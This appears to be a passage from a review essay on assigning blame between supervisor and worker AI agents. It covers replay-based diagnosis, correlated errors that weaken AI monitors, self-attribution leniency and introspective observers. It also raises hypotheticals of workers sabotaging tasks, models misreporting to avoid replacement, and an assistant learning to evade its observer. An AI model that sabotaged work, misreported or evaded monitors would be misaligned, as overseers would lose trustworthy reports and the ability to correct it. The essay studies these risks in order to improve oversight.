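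The same researchers also varied the size of the workers. With the orchestrator's reasoning off, increasing the workers from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the GAIA score from 7.9 to 12.7. With reasoning on, the score was 23.0 for both sizes. An owner who tested only with reasoning on would conclude that the larger workers were no better than the smaller ones. One likely reason is that an orchestrator delegates less when it reasons. Its average number of tool calls fell from 2.7 to 1.1 per task, so the quality of the workers had fewer chances to affect the score.

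Many published tests swap only the supervisor or only the worker. *AOrchestra* (2026) replaced a strong orchestrator with a much smaller model while keeping the same worker model, and accuracy fell from 80% to 57%. The orchestrator clearly matters in that system, but calculating the workers' share, or the interaction between orchestrator and workers, would also require testing both orchestrators with a different worker model.

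A component's share can also be negative. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts of a single agent: tools, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. Planning had a negative Shapley value on both arithmetic word problems and questions that required looking up facts. On the word problems, the agent with all five parts got 24% right, while the best combination of three got 43%. The share of reflection, in which an agent reviews its own work, was 6.5 points on the word problems but only 0.4 on the factual questions. A supervisor's share on one kind of task therefore may not carry over to another.

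The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so developers of larger systems look for shortcuts. Lu and colleagues found that removing one agent at a time identified the important agents about as well as testing many combinations, using between a twelfth and a half of the resources. With only a worker and a supervisor, this shortcut is hardly worth taking, because it saves one combination out of four and can't measure the interaction between the two.

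### Credit as a training signal

Developers also estimate credit to train the components. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a training method in which a planner (a kind of orchestrator) assigns subtasks to workers. One model plays all the roles, with different instructions for each. A run scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To calculate a worker's credit, SHARP masks that worker's part of the run, keeps the rest, and subtracts the new score from the original one. The paper presents this comparison, with one worker removed, as an approximation to the Shapley value.

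The planner has no such test. Its credit is

planner's credit = λ × average over workers of max(worker's credit, 0),

where λ is a constant that sets the scale. SHARP never removes or replaces the planner, so this formula measures how much the workers mattered and assumes that the planner deserves a proportional reward.

The assumption fails in some ordinary cases. Suppose a planner sends two workers to find the same fact, and both succeed. Masking either one doesn't change the result, so both workers get zero credit and so does the planner, even if sending a backup was sensible. On a failed run the original score is 0, so no worker's credit can be positive, and the planner's credit is zero whether its plan was hopeless or a worker ruined a good one. SHARP also gives every role a separate reward for the final result, so bad plans still lower the planner's reward. But that reward doesn't show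 whether the planner or a worker made the mistake.

The credit seems useful for training. On questions that require several lookups, the score rose from 47.0 to 47.6 when only the planner received credit, to 48.0 when only the workers did, and to 50.8 when both did. This is only weak evidence that the credit is accurate, since a rough signal can also help a model learn.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that would treat the planner like any other agent. To see how a team would do without a particular agent, the method replays the original run up to that agent's first turn. From then on, the agent produces only a baseline output, such as nothing or a fixed reference model's answer, and the other agents respond anew. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

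The same idea works for individual actions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) takes a recorded run of one agent and replaces a random subset of its actions with actions drawn from a baseline policy. As long as the altered run matches the recorded one, the method reuses the recorded events, including chance events. Where the runs differ, it simulates new events. Averaging the change in outcome over many subsets, with suitable weights, gives each action's Shapley value. Reusing the recorded chance events helps separate luck from skill. For example, if a reward depends only on a coin toss, the agent's last action before the toss gets no credit for a lucky result.

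Their experiments use small artificial worlds, but one of them shows how much credit depends on the baseline. An agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. Every step gets nearly the same credit when measured against random behaviour, because a random agent would probably go wrong at any of them. When the baseline instead heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them anyway.

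Li, Lee and Bareinboim's baseline during training is the agent's own usual behaviour. With this baseline, a supervisor at the refund desk that checks every refund would, oddly, get no credit for the check that stopped a wrong one, because its usual behaviour would have stopped that refund too. If the baseline were a supervisor that approves everything, the same check would get full credit.

All of these methods need altered runs. When one agent's message changes, every later agent may respond differently, which adds cost and noise. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) avoids this by using one recorded run. A language model traces each scored part of the final answer back through the messages it came from, and a formula divides the credit among the agents whose contributions that part depends on. On a medical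 question-answering team, this method took 86% fewer model calls than testing all the combinations and ranked the agents similarly.

The method relies on the language model to trace the sources correctly, and it credits only content. A supervisor that approves or blocks without comment adds no text to the answer, so it would presumably get little or no credit even if its refusals prevented serious errors. Jiang and colleagues report cases where an agent contributed little content but its failure did a lot of damage.

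### How ReplayRCA tests a diagnosis

A swap averages over many tasks, but after an incident the owner wants to know about one run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether a model can find a repair for a failed run. It carries out the proposed repair and checks whether it works, rather than comparing the diagnosis with an annotator's label.

The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online shop where a worker model issues refunds, cancels orders, corrects stock records and emails customers. The simulation is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always produce the same results. A program checks the final state exactly, down to the cent. The test of a diagnosis has five steps:

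1. A model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action.
2. The program restores the office to its state just before that step. It repeats all the earlier actions and verifies that every result is identical to the recorded one.
3. It carries out the replacement action and gives the worker the result.
4. The same worker continues on its own to the end. The program repeats this five times, because the worker's choices vary.
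5. The program restores the same state again, carries out the worker's original action, and lets the worker continue another five times.

The last step is the placebo. It measures how often the worker would have recovered just by getting another try. The score is

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action,

in percentage points. The program also deletes free-text explanations from the replacement and shortens other text, so that the diagnosing model can't simply send the worker instructions.

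The placebo makes a large difference. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at a random step with the worker's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without the placebo, a model that picked steps at random and changed nothing would seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures, but with it, random restarts scored −0.6.

### One failure worked through

In one run of 44 steps, a customer wanted compensation for late deliveries. The program found only one fault in the result, a missing or incomplete email to the customer. The thirteen models that examined the run proposed different repairs, including these:

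| Replacement | Success after replacement | Success after original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different email at step 43 | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| Looking up an order at step 34 | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| A larger refund at step 42 | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

For the new email, 5/5 is 100% and 1/5 is 20%, which gives +80. Seven of the thirteen models got this score.

The negative score probably arose because one model replaced the worker's €2.66 refund at step 42 with €12.26. The program had found no fault with the original refunds, so the change probably introduced an error that the worker didn't correct afterwards. The placebo at step 42 did fairly well because it repeated a correct refund and left the worker to write a new email, whereas the placebo at step 43 repeated the faulty email.

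With five continuations on each side, a single score is a rough estimate. If the new email had made no difference, chance would still split the six successes 5 to 1 in its favour about 2% of the time. For the refund, chance would produce a 3 to 0 split against the replacement about 8% of the time.

### Thirteen models after the fact

Canale and Soulis showed thirteen models the full runs of 62 such failures and told them that each run had failed. They had kept only failures that the worker tended to repeat. Grok 4.7 had the highest average repair, +51.3 points (95% interval about 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order of the models means little. The Claude models also ran below their maximum effort. At maximum effort, Haiku scored +47.4,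 about 15 points more. GPT-6.1 Sol gained only 4.5 points between medium and maximum effort, which could easily be chance.

No model repaired 5 of the 62 failures. Some runs contain several independent mistakes, and a single action can't correct them all.

Always naming the last step works badly here. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its score from +45.2 to +28.1. Agreement with other models also did not reliably identify the best repair. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth on causal repair.

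GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice and chose the same step 74% of the time. Its average score changed by only 3.5 points, but its score on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. A model with a fairly stable overall score can therefore still vary in its diagnosis of a particular failure. This may be the most useful result for an owner with one incident, who would do well to ask for several diagnoses and replay each one.

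### Supervising the same runs live

In a second test, five models supervised recordings of the same 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones, without knowing how each would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and could allow the action or replace it. It could intervene only once per run, and each intervention carried a 5-point penalty. The program then measured the effect by replay, as before.

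| Supervisor | Average effect, 62 failing runs | Average effect, 25 succeeding runs | Interventions, failing / succeeding | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45.5 | +0.8 | 59 / 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +43.5 | +0.8 | 62 / 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +35.5 | 0.0 | 61 / 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +32.9 | +0.8 | 62 / 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +30.6 | 0.0 | 62 / 3 | +18.1 |

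Sol's net score is its average effect minus a deduction of 5 points per intervention. Sol's average effect over all 87 runs was (62 × 30.6 + 25 × 0)/87 = 21.8 points. It intervened 65 times, so the deduction averaged 65 × 5/87 = 3.7 points per run. The net score is 21.8 − 3.7 = 18.1.

This score depends heavily on the mix of runs, because 71% of them were going to fail. If only 5% of a shop's runs were going to fail and Sol behaved as it did in the test, the failing runs would contribute 0.05 × (30.6 − 5) = 1.28 points. False alarms on the others would subtract 0.95 × 0.12 × 5 = 0.57, leaving a net benefit of about 0.7 points per run. Luna, which raised more false alarms, would fall to about 0.6 and lose its small lead over Sol.

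DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came second even though it had been the worker in 41 of the 62 failures. It ran without extended reasoning as a worker and with the maximum as a supervisor. A second copy of a model can apparently stop many of the first copy's mistakes if it uses more reasoning, at least for mistakes of this kind.

### Why a good diagnosis may not prevent a failure

Sol was among the better models at repairing failures afterwards, with +45.2 points, but on the same 62 runs it scored +30.6 as a live supervisor. The difference of 14.5 points (calculated before rounding) was statistically significant. None of the three other models that took both tests showed a significant difference.

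A live supervisor has fewer steps to choose from because it can act only before irreversible actions, but this explains little of the difference. In 90% of its valid diagnoses after the fact, Sol had chosen a step where it could also have intervened live, and repairs at those steps averaged +48.2.

The timing and type of Sol's live interventions seem more important. Sol tended to intervene early, on average about a third of the way through the sequence, and in 40% of the runs it intervened before the step it later named as the mistake. In 81% of its interventions, it had the worker read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41–48% for the other supervisors. The worker still had to draw the right conclusion from what it read. If the worker made the same mistake later, Sol could not intervene again because it had already used its one chance.

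If a replacement action found with hindsight repairs a run, the supervisor could have prevented the failure by taking that action, but this doesn't show that it should have known to do so. The difference matters when an owner assigns fault. A fairer test would give several other supervisors only what the original could see at the time and count how many intervene successfully.

### How far the results reach

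All of these results come from one simulated office. Three small models produced the failures, and one of those models produced two thirds of them. Canale and Soulis expect the procedure to work wherever one can restore the environment and check the outcome automatically, but they haven't tested it elsewhere.

Another weakness of the live test is that all the failing runs came from three weaker workers, while 18 of the 25 successful ones came from a stronger fourth. A supervisor that recognised the stronger worker's style could have scored well without judging the actions. Canale and Soulis checked for this by adding six successful runs by the weaker workers. If supervisors were relying on style, they should have raised more false alarms on the weaker workers' successes, but they raised fewer, 8% compared with 18% for the stronger worker. This is reassuring, but the weaker workers had only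 13 successful runs in total. A better design would use equal numbers of failures and successes from each worker.

The workers were also trying to complete the task. Replay depends on this because the same worker continues after the repair. A worker deliberately undermining the task could do so again a few steps later. If it did, no single replacement would succeed, so every step would score zero, including the one where the sabotage began.

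Even when workers are honest, a repair can fix the outcome without correcting the original mistake. In Canale and Soulis's example, a worker skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the worker read the policy at step 5 could save the run, and so could making it issue the right refund at step 40. Both repairs count as successful under replay, much as they do under the but-for test.

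ReplayRCA replaces only the worker's actions, but an owner could use the same procedure on a recorded supervisor. Suppose the worker submitted $400 instead of $40 and the supervisor approved it. If the worker submits $40 in the replay, all five continuations succeed. If it submits $400, the supervisor reviews the amount again and catches the error in two of five, so the worker's step scores +60. If the supervisor refuses the $400, the worker corrects it in four of five continuations. If the supervisor repeats its approval, every continuation ends in the loss, so the supervisor's step scores +80.

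These scores don't mean the supervisor is more responsible than the worker. They add up to 140, so they can't be shares of a single loss. The supervisor's score is higher partly because the placebo for the worker's step gives the supervisor another chance to catch the error, while the placebo for the approval repeats the miss. To divide the credit, the owner would have to test the two corrections separately and together, then calculate Shapley values, which would still depend on the baseline.

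### Events that nobody can rerun

OpsWorld can undo a refund because its customers and bank are data in a program. A real shop can test many refund errors by restoring a copy of its database and connecting it to a fake payment tool, but it can't undo an email that a customer has read. If the customer's reply would have affected what the worker did next, someone has to simulate that reply, and the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. The same problem arises with websites, prices and other people's decisions, all of which may have changed since the original run. Recorded tool results help only until the replacement action leads the worker to request something that isn't in the trace.

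Language models also vary from one run to the next, so replays from a given point can estimate how often the result is good but can't establish what would have happened in the original run. If a refusal leads to a good result in four of five replays, the original run might still have ended badly with a refusal.

The owner can still test the supervisor's decision without restoring the outside world. If the trace contains the supervisor's complete input, the owner can resubmit it a hundred times with payments blocked. If the supervisor approves the wrong refund 95 times, it will probably miss similar errors, and the shop should change the supervisor's instructions or replace the supervisor. If it approves the refund only 5 times, the original miss was unusual. The test requires the same version of the model, and the vendor may have changed the model since the incident. The test also doesn't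 show whether a refusal would have prevented the loss, because that depends on what the worker would have tried next.

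## Supervisors that repeat, relay or share the worker's errors

When the supervisor at the refund desk approves a wrong refund, the trace records the approval but usually not the reason for it. The supervisor may have repeated what the worker told it, made the same mistake independently, or judged the refund leniently because the decision appeared to be its own work. The owner needs to know which, because better evidence won't help a supervisor that misreads it the same way the worker does.

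### An auditor that passes accusations on

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulates a six-step supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. A separate agent handles each step and files a report, in which it can raise an alarm and name the step where it thinks a fault began. The agents don't see one another's reports. Half of the runs contain one fault, either a quantity that contradicts earlier figures or a missing document, and the other half are identical but have no fault. Afterwards an auditor, a different language model, reads either the six reports or the raw documentation and names the step where the fault began.

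The study's registered hypothesis was that shared responsibility discourages agents from raising alarms, especially in longer chains, but the data did not support it. Most of the results below come instead from exploratory analyses, though Arslan later repeated the main one under plans fixed in advance.

In 59.5% of the faulty runs analysed with GPT-4.1 mini playing the six agents, no agent named the true step. In those runs, the auditor found the true step 60.3% of the time from the raw documentation but only 4.1% of the time from the reports. Picking one of the five possible steps at random would have been right 20% of the time, so the reports led the auditor towards the wrong step as well as leaving out information.

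To isolate the cause, Arslan deleted the line with the suspected step from each report but kept the alarm, the type of fault and the written description. The table shows how often the auditor then found the true step.

| Agents | True step among their suggestions? | With the line | Without the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
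| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Whether deleting the line helps depends on how often the agents are right. With GPT-4.1 mini agents, deleting it gains 41.2 points when no agent is right and loses 14.7 when at least one is (calculated before rounding), so deletion helps overall if no agent is right in more than about 26% of runs. The actual share was 59.5%, partly because these agents nearly always blamed the first step for a missing document. For the Claude agents, the break-even point is about 25% and the actual share was 27%, so deletion made almost no difference overall.

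More capable auditors had the same weakness. With the line present, in the runs where no agent was right, GPT-5 found the true step 5% and 16% of the time, depending on which model had played the agents, and Claude Sonnet 5 found it 13.5% and 46% of the time. Deleting the line improved all four figures. In a second simulation, about software delivery, deletion helped even more and had no clear downside.

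Arslan also gave the auditor runs without a fault, and told it there might be none. The auditor accused nobody in the 7,996 runs where every agent stayed silent. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor accused an innocent party in 34% of runs with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 63% with Claude agents. Arslan concludes that the auditor relays more than it checks. The false alarms support this, but the silent runs are weaker evidence, since a perfect auditor would also have accused nobody. Faulty runs in which every agent stayed silent would be a better test, because only an auditor that checks would find those faults.

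In 95% of the faulty runs, the auditor chose a step that some agent had already suggested, so an owner should not count the auditor's agreement with an agent as a second opinion. Claude Code's developers partly avoid this problem by removing the worker's prose from what the classifier reads. At the refund desk, the owner could likewise give the supervisor the order record and the proposed payment, but not the worker's statement that the parcel is lost.

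### Whether agents excuse their own company

The agents may accuse the wrong step because they are protecting their own side. In some of Arslan's runs, the six steps were split among several companies, and the raw figures seemed to show such a bias. With six companies, Claude agents named the faulty step 64% of the time when another company was at fault and 19% of the time when their own was. For GPT-4.1 mini agents, the figures were 37% and 6%.

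But with six companies, each company has only one step, so an agent whose own company is at fault is always the agent at the faulty step. It finds the fault in the material it has just received and suspects an earlier step. Agents later in the chain are further from the fault, so the comparison between companies also compared agents at different distances from it.

Arslan separated loyalty from position by using runs in which one company owned all six steps, so no agent had another company to blame. Among agents one step after the fault, accuracy still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending only on where the fault had entered. The apparent loyalty disappeared when position was held fixed. Accuracy was then much the same with one company as with three, at 97.7% and 97.6% for one position, 16.4% and 17.3% for another, and 5.4% and 1.6% for a third.

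Li and colleagues kept the trace the same, so distance can't explain the self-excusing they found. But Arslan's result shows how easily an owner could misread ordinary records. At the refund desk, the worker always acts before the supervisor. If each blames the other, the owner can't tell whether bias or position is the cause without putting the same model in both positions.

### Wrong answers that models have in common

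A supervisor that ignores the worker's conclusion and reads the evidence for itself can still make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers in two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more than others, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

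Random picking is a low baseline, because models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. But a supervisor that would choose the same wrong answer as the worker will approve it, whatever the reason. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, because some of their mistakes matched mistakes in the key.

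Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the overlap with a score that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they are independent, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. The score is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

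where observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to every answer, and chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones had higher scores, and this was true even though the comparison paired only models from different developers.

They also found that judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. Across nine judges, the correlation between similarity and marks, after controlling for accuracy, was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of answers from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model got only 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model got 51%.

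### How overlap lowers the catch rate

Newer models' errors still overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers in 400 cases. They were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors had been independent.

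To see what this means for supervision, suppose the worker and the supervisor are each wrong about a refund with probability *e*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Both are wrong with probability *e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*). Dividing this by *e* gives the share of the worker's errors that the supervisor misses, and subtracting that from 1 gives

catch rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − ρ).

With *e* = 8%, the catch rate is 92% if errors are independent and 40% if their correlation is ρ = 0.56. The table shows what these rates mean for 1,000 refunds, of which the worker gets 80 wrong. It also includes a weaker supervisor whose errors overlap little with the worker's. This supervisor's accuracy is the average that Hossain and colleagues report for five small open models, and its error correlation is their average for pairs of a small and a frontier model.

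| Supervisor | Wrong refunds caught | Wrong refunds missed | Correct refunds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, independent | 74 | 6 | 74 |
| 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 32 | 48 | 32 |
| 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 44 | 36 | 304 |

A test on all 1,000 refunds would show the first two supervisors to be equally accurate, with 80 mistakes each. But the second makes more of its mistakes on refunds the worker also got wrong, where a supervisor's mistakes do the most harm. The third supervisor is much less accurate than the second but catches more of the worker's errors. Few shops would want it, though, because it stops about a third of all correct refunds.

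Using a supervisor from another vendor may not reduce shared errors much. The average error correlation between frontier models from different providers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models from one provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

Adding supervisors helps less than their number suggests. With an average correlation of ρ, *k* judges carry roughly as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if they had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*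 (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. This kind of overlap also makes two reviewers who work separately underestimate the number of errors.

However, the figure of 0.56 may be too high, because accurate judges all appear to make the same error when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently makes real errors in 4% of cases. Each judge would appear wrong nearly 8% of the time, and the apparent correlation would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but wrong labels affect it much more when judges make few mistakes of their own. The actual labels may have fewer errors than in this example. Even with a true correlation of 0.3, the catch rate would be 64%, far below 92%.

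In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers, a catch rate of 29%.

These models might accept almost any answer, so the researchers also had each of the six judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. For a model that caught half of the others' errors, these ratios would imply that it caught only about 10% to 30% of its own.

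*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its own generator makes. Mistakes the worker has actually made, and a person has confirmed, would therefore be better seeded errors than wrong refunds written by the owner or another model.

Most of the models that Jin and colleagues tested are small, and answers to questions about medical images are hard to check without working them out again. Refunds are easier to check when the order record contains the answer. The replay experiments are more encouraging, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped many of its own mistakes.

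### Leniency towards its own earlier action

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied a different reason for approving bad work. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the user showed the model an action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other versions, the action appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, and the model rated it in the same reply or the next one. They tested ten models on tasks that included fixing code and handling email.

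The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation implied that they had taken it. The researchers checked the ratings of code fixes against real tests. In the baseline, a randomly chosen fix that passed the tests had a 99% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen fix that failed. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own fix in the reply after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same reply. Most of the decline came from higher ratings for bad fixes. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve unsafe code that it had written after reading a planted instruction.

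Telling the model "you wrote this" in a new conversation had little effect. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when the researchers put another model's code in the conversation as if the tested model had written it. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the bias. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

This is different from a preference for one's own style, which would lead a model to favour text that resembles what it would write, wherever the text appears. In the experiment by Khullar and colleagues, the text was identical in both conditions, so style alone can't explain the change in ratings. It is also different from the effect Jin and colleagues found, since their models judged answers in a fresh context without knowing who had written them. That effect could come from shared errors, style, or both. When the models answered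 the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, they repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time, so shared errors probably explain much of it.

The owner of the refund desk could tell these causes apart by resubmitting a wrong refund that the supervisor had approved. If the supervisor rejects it in a new conversation, the earlier context was the problem. If it approves the refund there but rejects it after someone rewords the explanation without changing the facts, style is a likely cause. If it still approves, the two models probably share the error, or the supervisor is too lenient in general. The owner would need to try each version several times.

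Starting the supervisor in a fresh context, as Nowicki and Bhat do with their grader, should prevent most self-attribution bias, but it does nothing about errors that two copies of a model share.

Khullar and colleagues warn that their tasks are simple and don't include long working sessions. But their result shows that two copies of a model can behave as if they were colluding when neither intends to deceive anyone, so a pattern of lenient approvals is weak evidence of intent.

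### How many failures belong to the orchestrator

When the supervisors discussed so far fail, their failures mostly go unnoticed. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, however, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace most failures to the orchestrator. They built four systems for research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, each with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and GPT-4 or GPT-4o as the workers. People labelled every failure as the orchestrator's or a worker's, and attributed an average of 67.7% to the orchestrator. Its share was more than half in every system and highest in document retrieval, at 79%.

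The labelling rule probably produces part of this result. Annotators assigned planning and routing errors to the orchestrator and tool-use errors to the workers. If a worker misreads a web page and the orchestrator bases a bad plan on its report, both have made a mistake, but the failure can have only one label. In the retrieval system, one common problem was that the orchestrator failed to reconcile conflicting reports from its workers. At least one of two conflicting reports is usually wrong, so the earliest-error rule would assign some of these failures to a worker. If just over a quarter of the orchestrator's failures had begun with a worker's error, relabelling them would give the workers the majority of failures.

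Zhu, Chen and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that an orchestrator can compensate for a worker's failure by changing the plan, which puts more strain on the orchestrator and helps explain its higher failure rate. In another experiment, they replaced the workers' outputs with clean, correct evidence, and the main swings in the orchestrator's uncertainty about which worker to call next during a run shrank by about 85%. This suggests that much of the orchestrator's difficulty starts with what the workers send it, though the experiment measured uncertainty rather than failures.

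In a system like Magentic-One, the orchestrator also has more chances to fail than the workers, because it acts before every worker's turn and again at the end. If each run contains 12 orchestrator decisions and 6 worker actions, and each is equally likely to ruin the run, the orchestrator will cause two thirds of the failures even though it is as reliable per step as the workers.

Orchestrators may still matter as much as the study claims. The swap experiment by Żywot and colleagues, which didn't depend on anyone's labels, also found that the orchestrator's reasoning mattered more than the workers', so a developer could reasonably try to improve the orchestrator first. But the 67.7% figure is much weaker evidence that the workers are sound, because many of their errors count as orchestrator failures when the orchestrator is expected to recover from them.

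### An observer that shares the worker's weights

The evidence on shared errors and leniency favours a supervisor that is separate from the worker, but a separate supervisor has less access to what the worker computed. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests a supervisor that is a second role inside the same model. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, to answer questions about its own behaviour in a new role called the observer. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant (the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's behaviour) and can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's reply. The assistant doesn't see the observer's answers.

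The training questions, such as what the assistant would do if a user changed part of a request, had answers that the researchers could check against its actual behaviour. They then tested whether the observer could detect problems such as false claims, flattery and cheating on coding tasks. Each score below is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, averaged across the tests.

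| Method | Original assistant | Assistant after the training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 | 0.892 |
| Another model reads the transcript | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Observer | 0.907 | 0.899 |

To test whether access mattered, the researchers trained two larger models on the same questions about Qwen. Without Qwen's weights, these models scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This is evidence that sharing weights helps, but how much it helps is uncertain. Both models did worse than the outside model that read the transcript without this training, so part of the gap may come from how well the training suited them. When the models could reason before answering, the observer scored 0.823 and an outside model scored 0.822.

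How useful access is depends on the question. If the worker at the refund desk falsely claims to have opened an order record, the observer may have useful information about that claim that another model could not get from the transcript. If the worker misreads the refund policy, an observer with the same weights may well misread it too. The experiment mostly tested questions of the first kind. To find out whether the customer is entitled to the money, an owner would still need a check against the policy and the order record, preferably by something that doesn't make the worker's mistakes.

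Sharing weights also makes it harder to say what the observer contributes. Training the observer changed the assistant, even though the researchers tried to keep the assistant's behaviour the same. Asking the assistant what it had done became almost as informative as asking the observer. The outside reader improved least, which suggests that the changes visible in the transcripts were not the main reason, but the experiment can't separate the possible causes.

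The observer scores 0.131 more than direct questions do on the original assistant, but only 0.007 more on the trained one. An owner who compared the two methods after the training might conclude that the observer was nearly worthless, even though the observer's training had made the assistant easier to question. The owner also cannot replace the observer alone, because removing the training would also bring back the original assistant.

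The paper also warns that any bad tendencies the assistant acquired in later training might spread to the observer. The owner would then have two reports from a single model, and their agreement would be little evidence that either was right. The paper advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since this could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

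## Incentives to hide who was responsible

So far, the worker and the supervisor at the refund desk have made honest mistakes. Now suppose one of them benefits when the owner misunderstands what happened, perhaps because the owner replaces any model that seems responsible for a loss. That model has an incentive to write misleading reports, so the owner has to consider what the model that wrote a report stood to gain from it.

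Economists have studied this problem among people for decades. Hidden action, or moral hazard, occurs when the principal can't see what someone does after getting the job, such as a supervisor approving refunds without opening the order record. Hidden information, or adverse selection, occurs when someone knows a relevant fact that the principal doesn't, such as a worker's own tendency to misread foreign receipts. Collusion is a secret agreement to mislead the principal. Most of the theory assumes people who want money and dislike effort, and it is far from obvious that it applies to models.

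### Sharing a joint result

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) studies why the simplest way to make several people care about a result, giving each a share of it, fails. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) restates the problem as how to pay team members who can observe the team's total output but not one another's effort.

Suppose two partners each choose an effort *a*, which adds *a* dollars to their joint output and costs the partner *a*²/2 dollars. A partner who kept every dollar would choose *a* = 1, where a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. If the partners split the output equally, each gets only 50 cents of every extra dollar and chooses *a* = 1/2. Output falls from $2 to $1, and the surplus after the cost of effort falls from $1 to 75 cents. Changing the shares can't solve this, because each partner would have to receive all of every extra dollar to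 choose *a* = 1, and the shares of a dollar can't add up to more than one dollar.

A group penalty can prevent shirking without anyone having to find out who shirked. Each partner receives $1 if output reaches $2, and nothing otherwise. If one partner puts in full effort, the other earns $1 at a cost of 50 cents by doing the same, and earns nothing by doing less.

An outsider has to keep the forfeited money, because the partners would be tempted to share it if they held it themselves. But if output comes to $1.99, the outsider keeps all of it, and so would gladly pay one partner to fall a cent short. The penalty also leaves a second stable outcome in which neither partner works, because a partner working alone would have to put in an effort of 2, which costs $2, to earn $1.

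According to *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987), Holmström's penalty doesn't generally produce the best effort when the partners dislike risk. Rasmusen finds that the most widely effective scheme that keeps all the money inside the team is a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result.

An owner who replaced both models after every wrong refund would be using a group penalty. The output of the partners above depends only on effort, but a refund can be wrong even when both models do their jobs well. The models would therefore sometimes be penalized despite good work, as Wolitzky's partners are.

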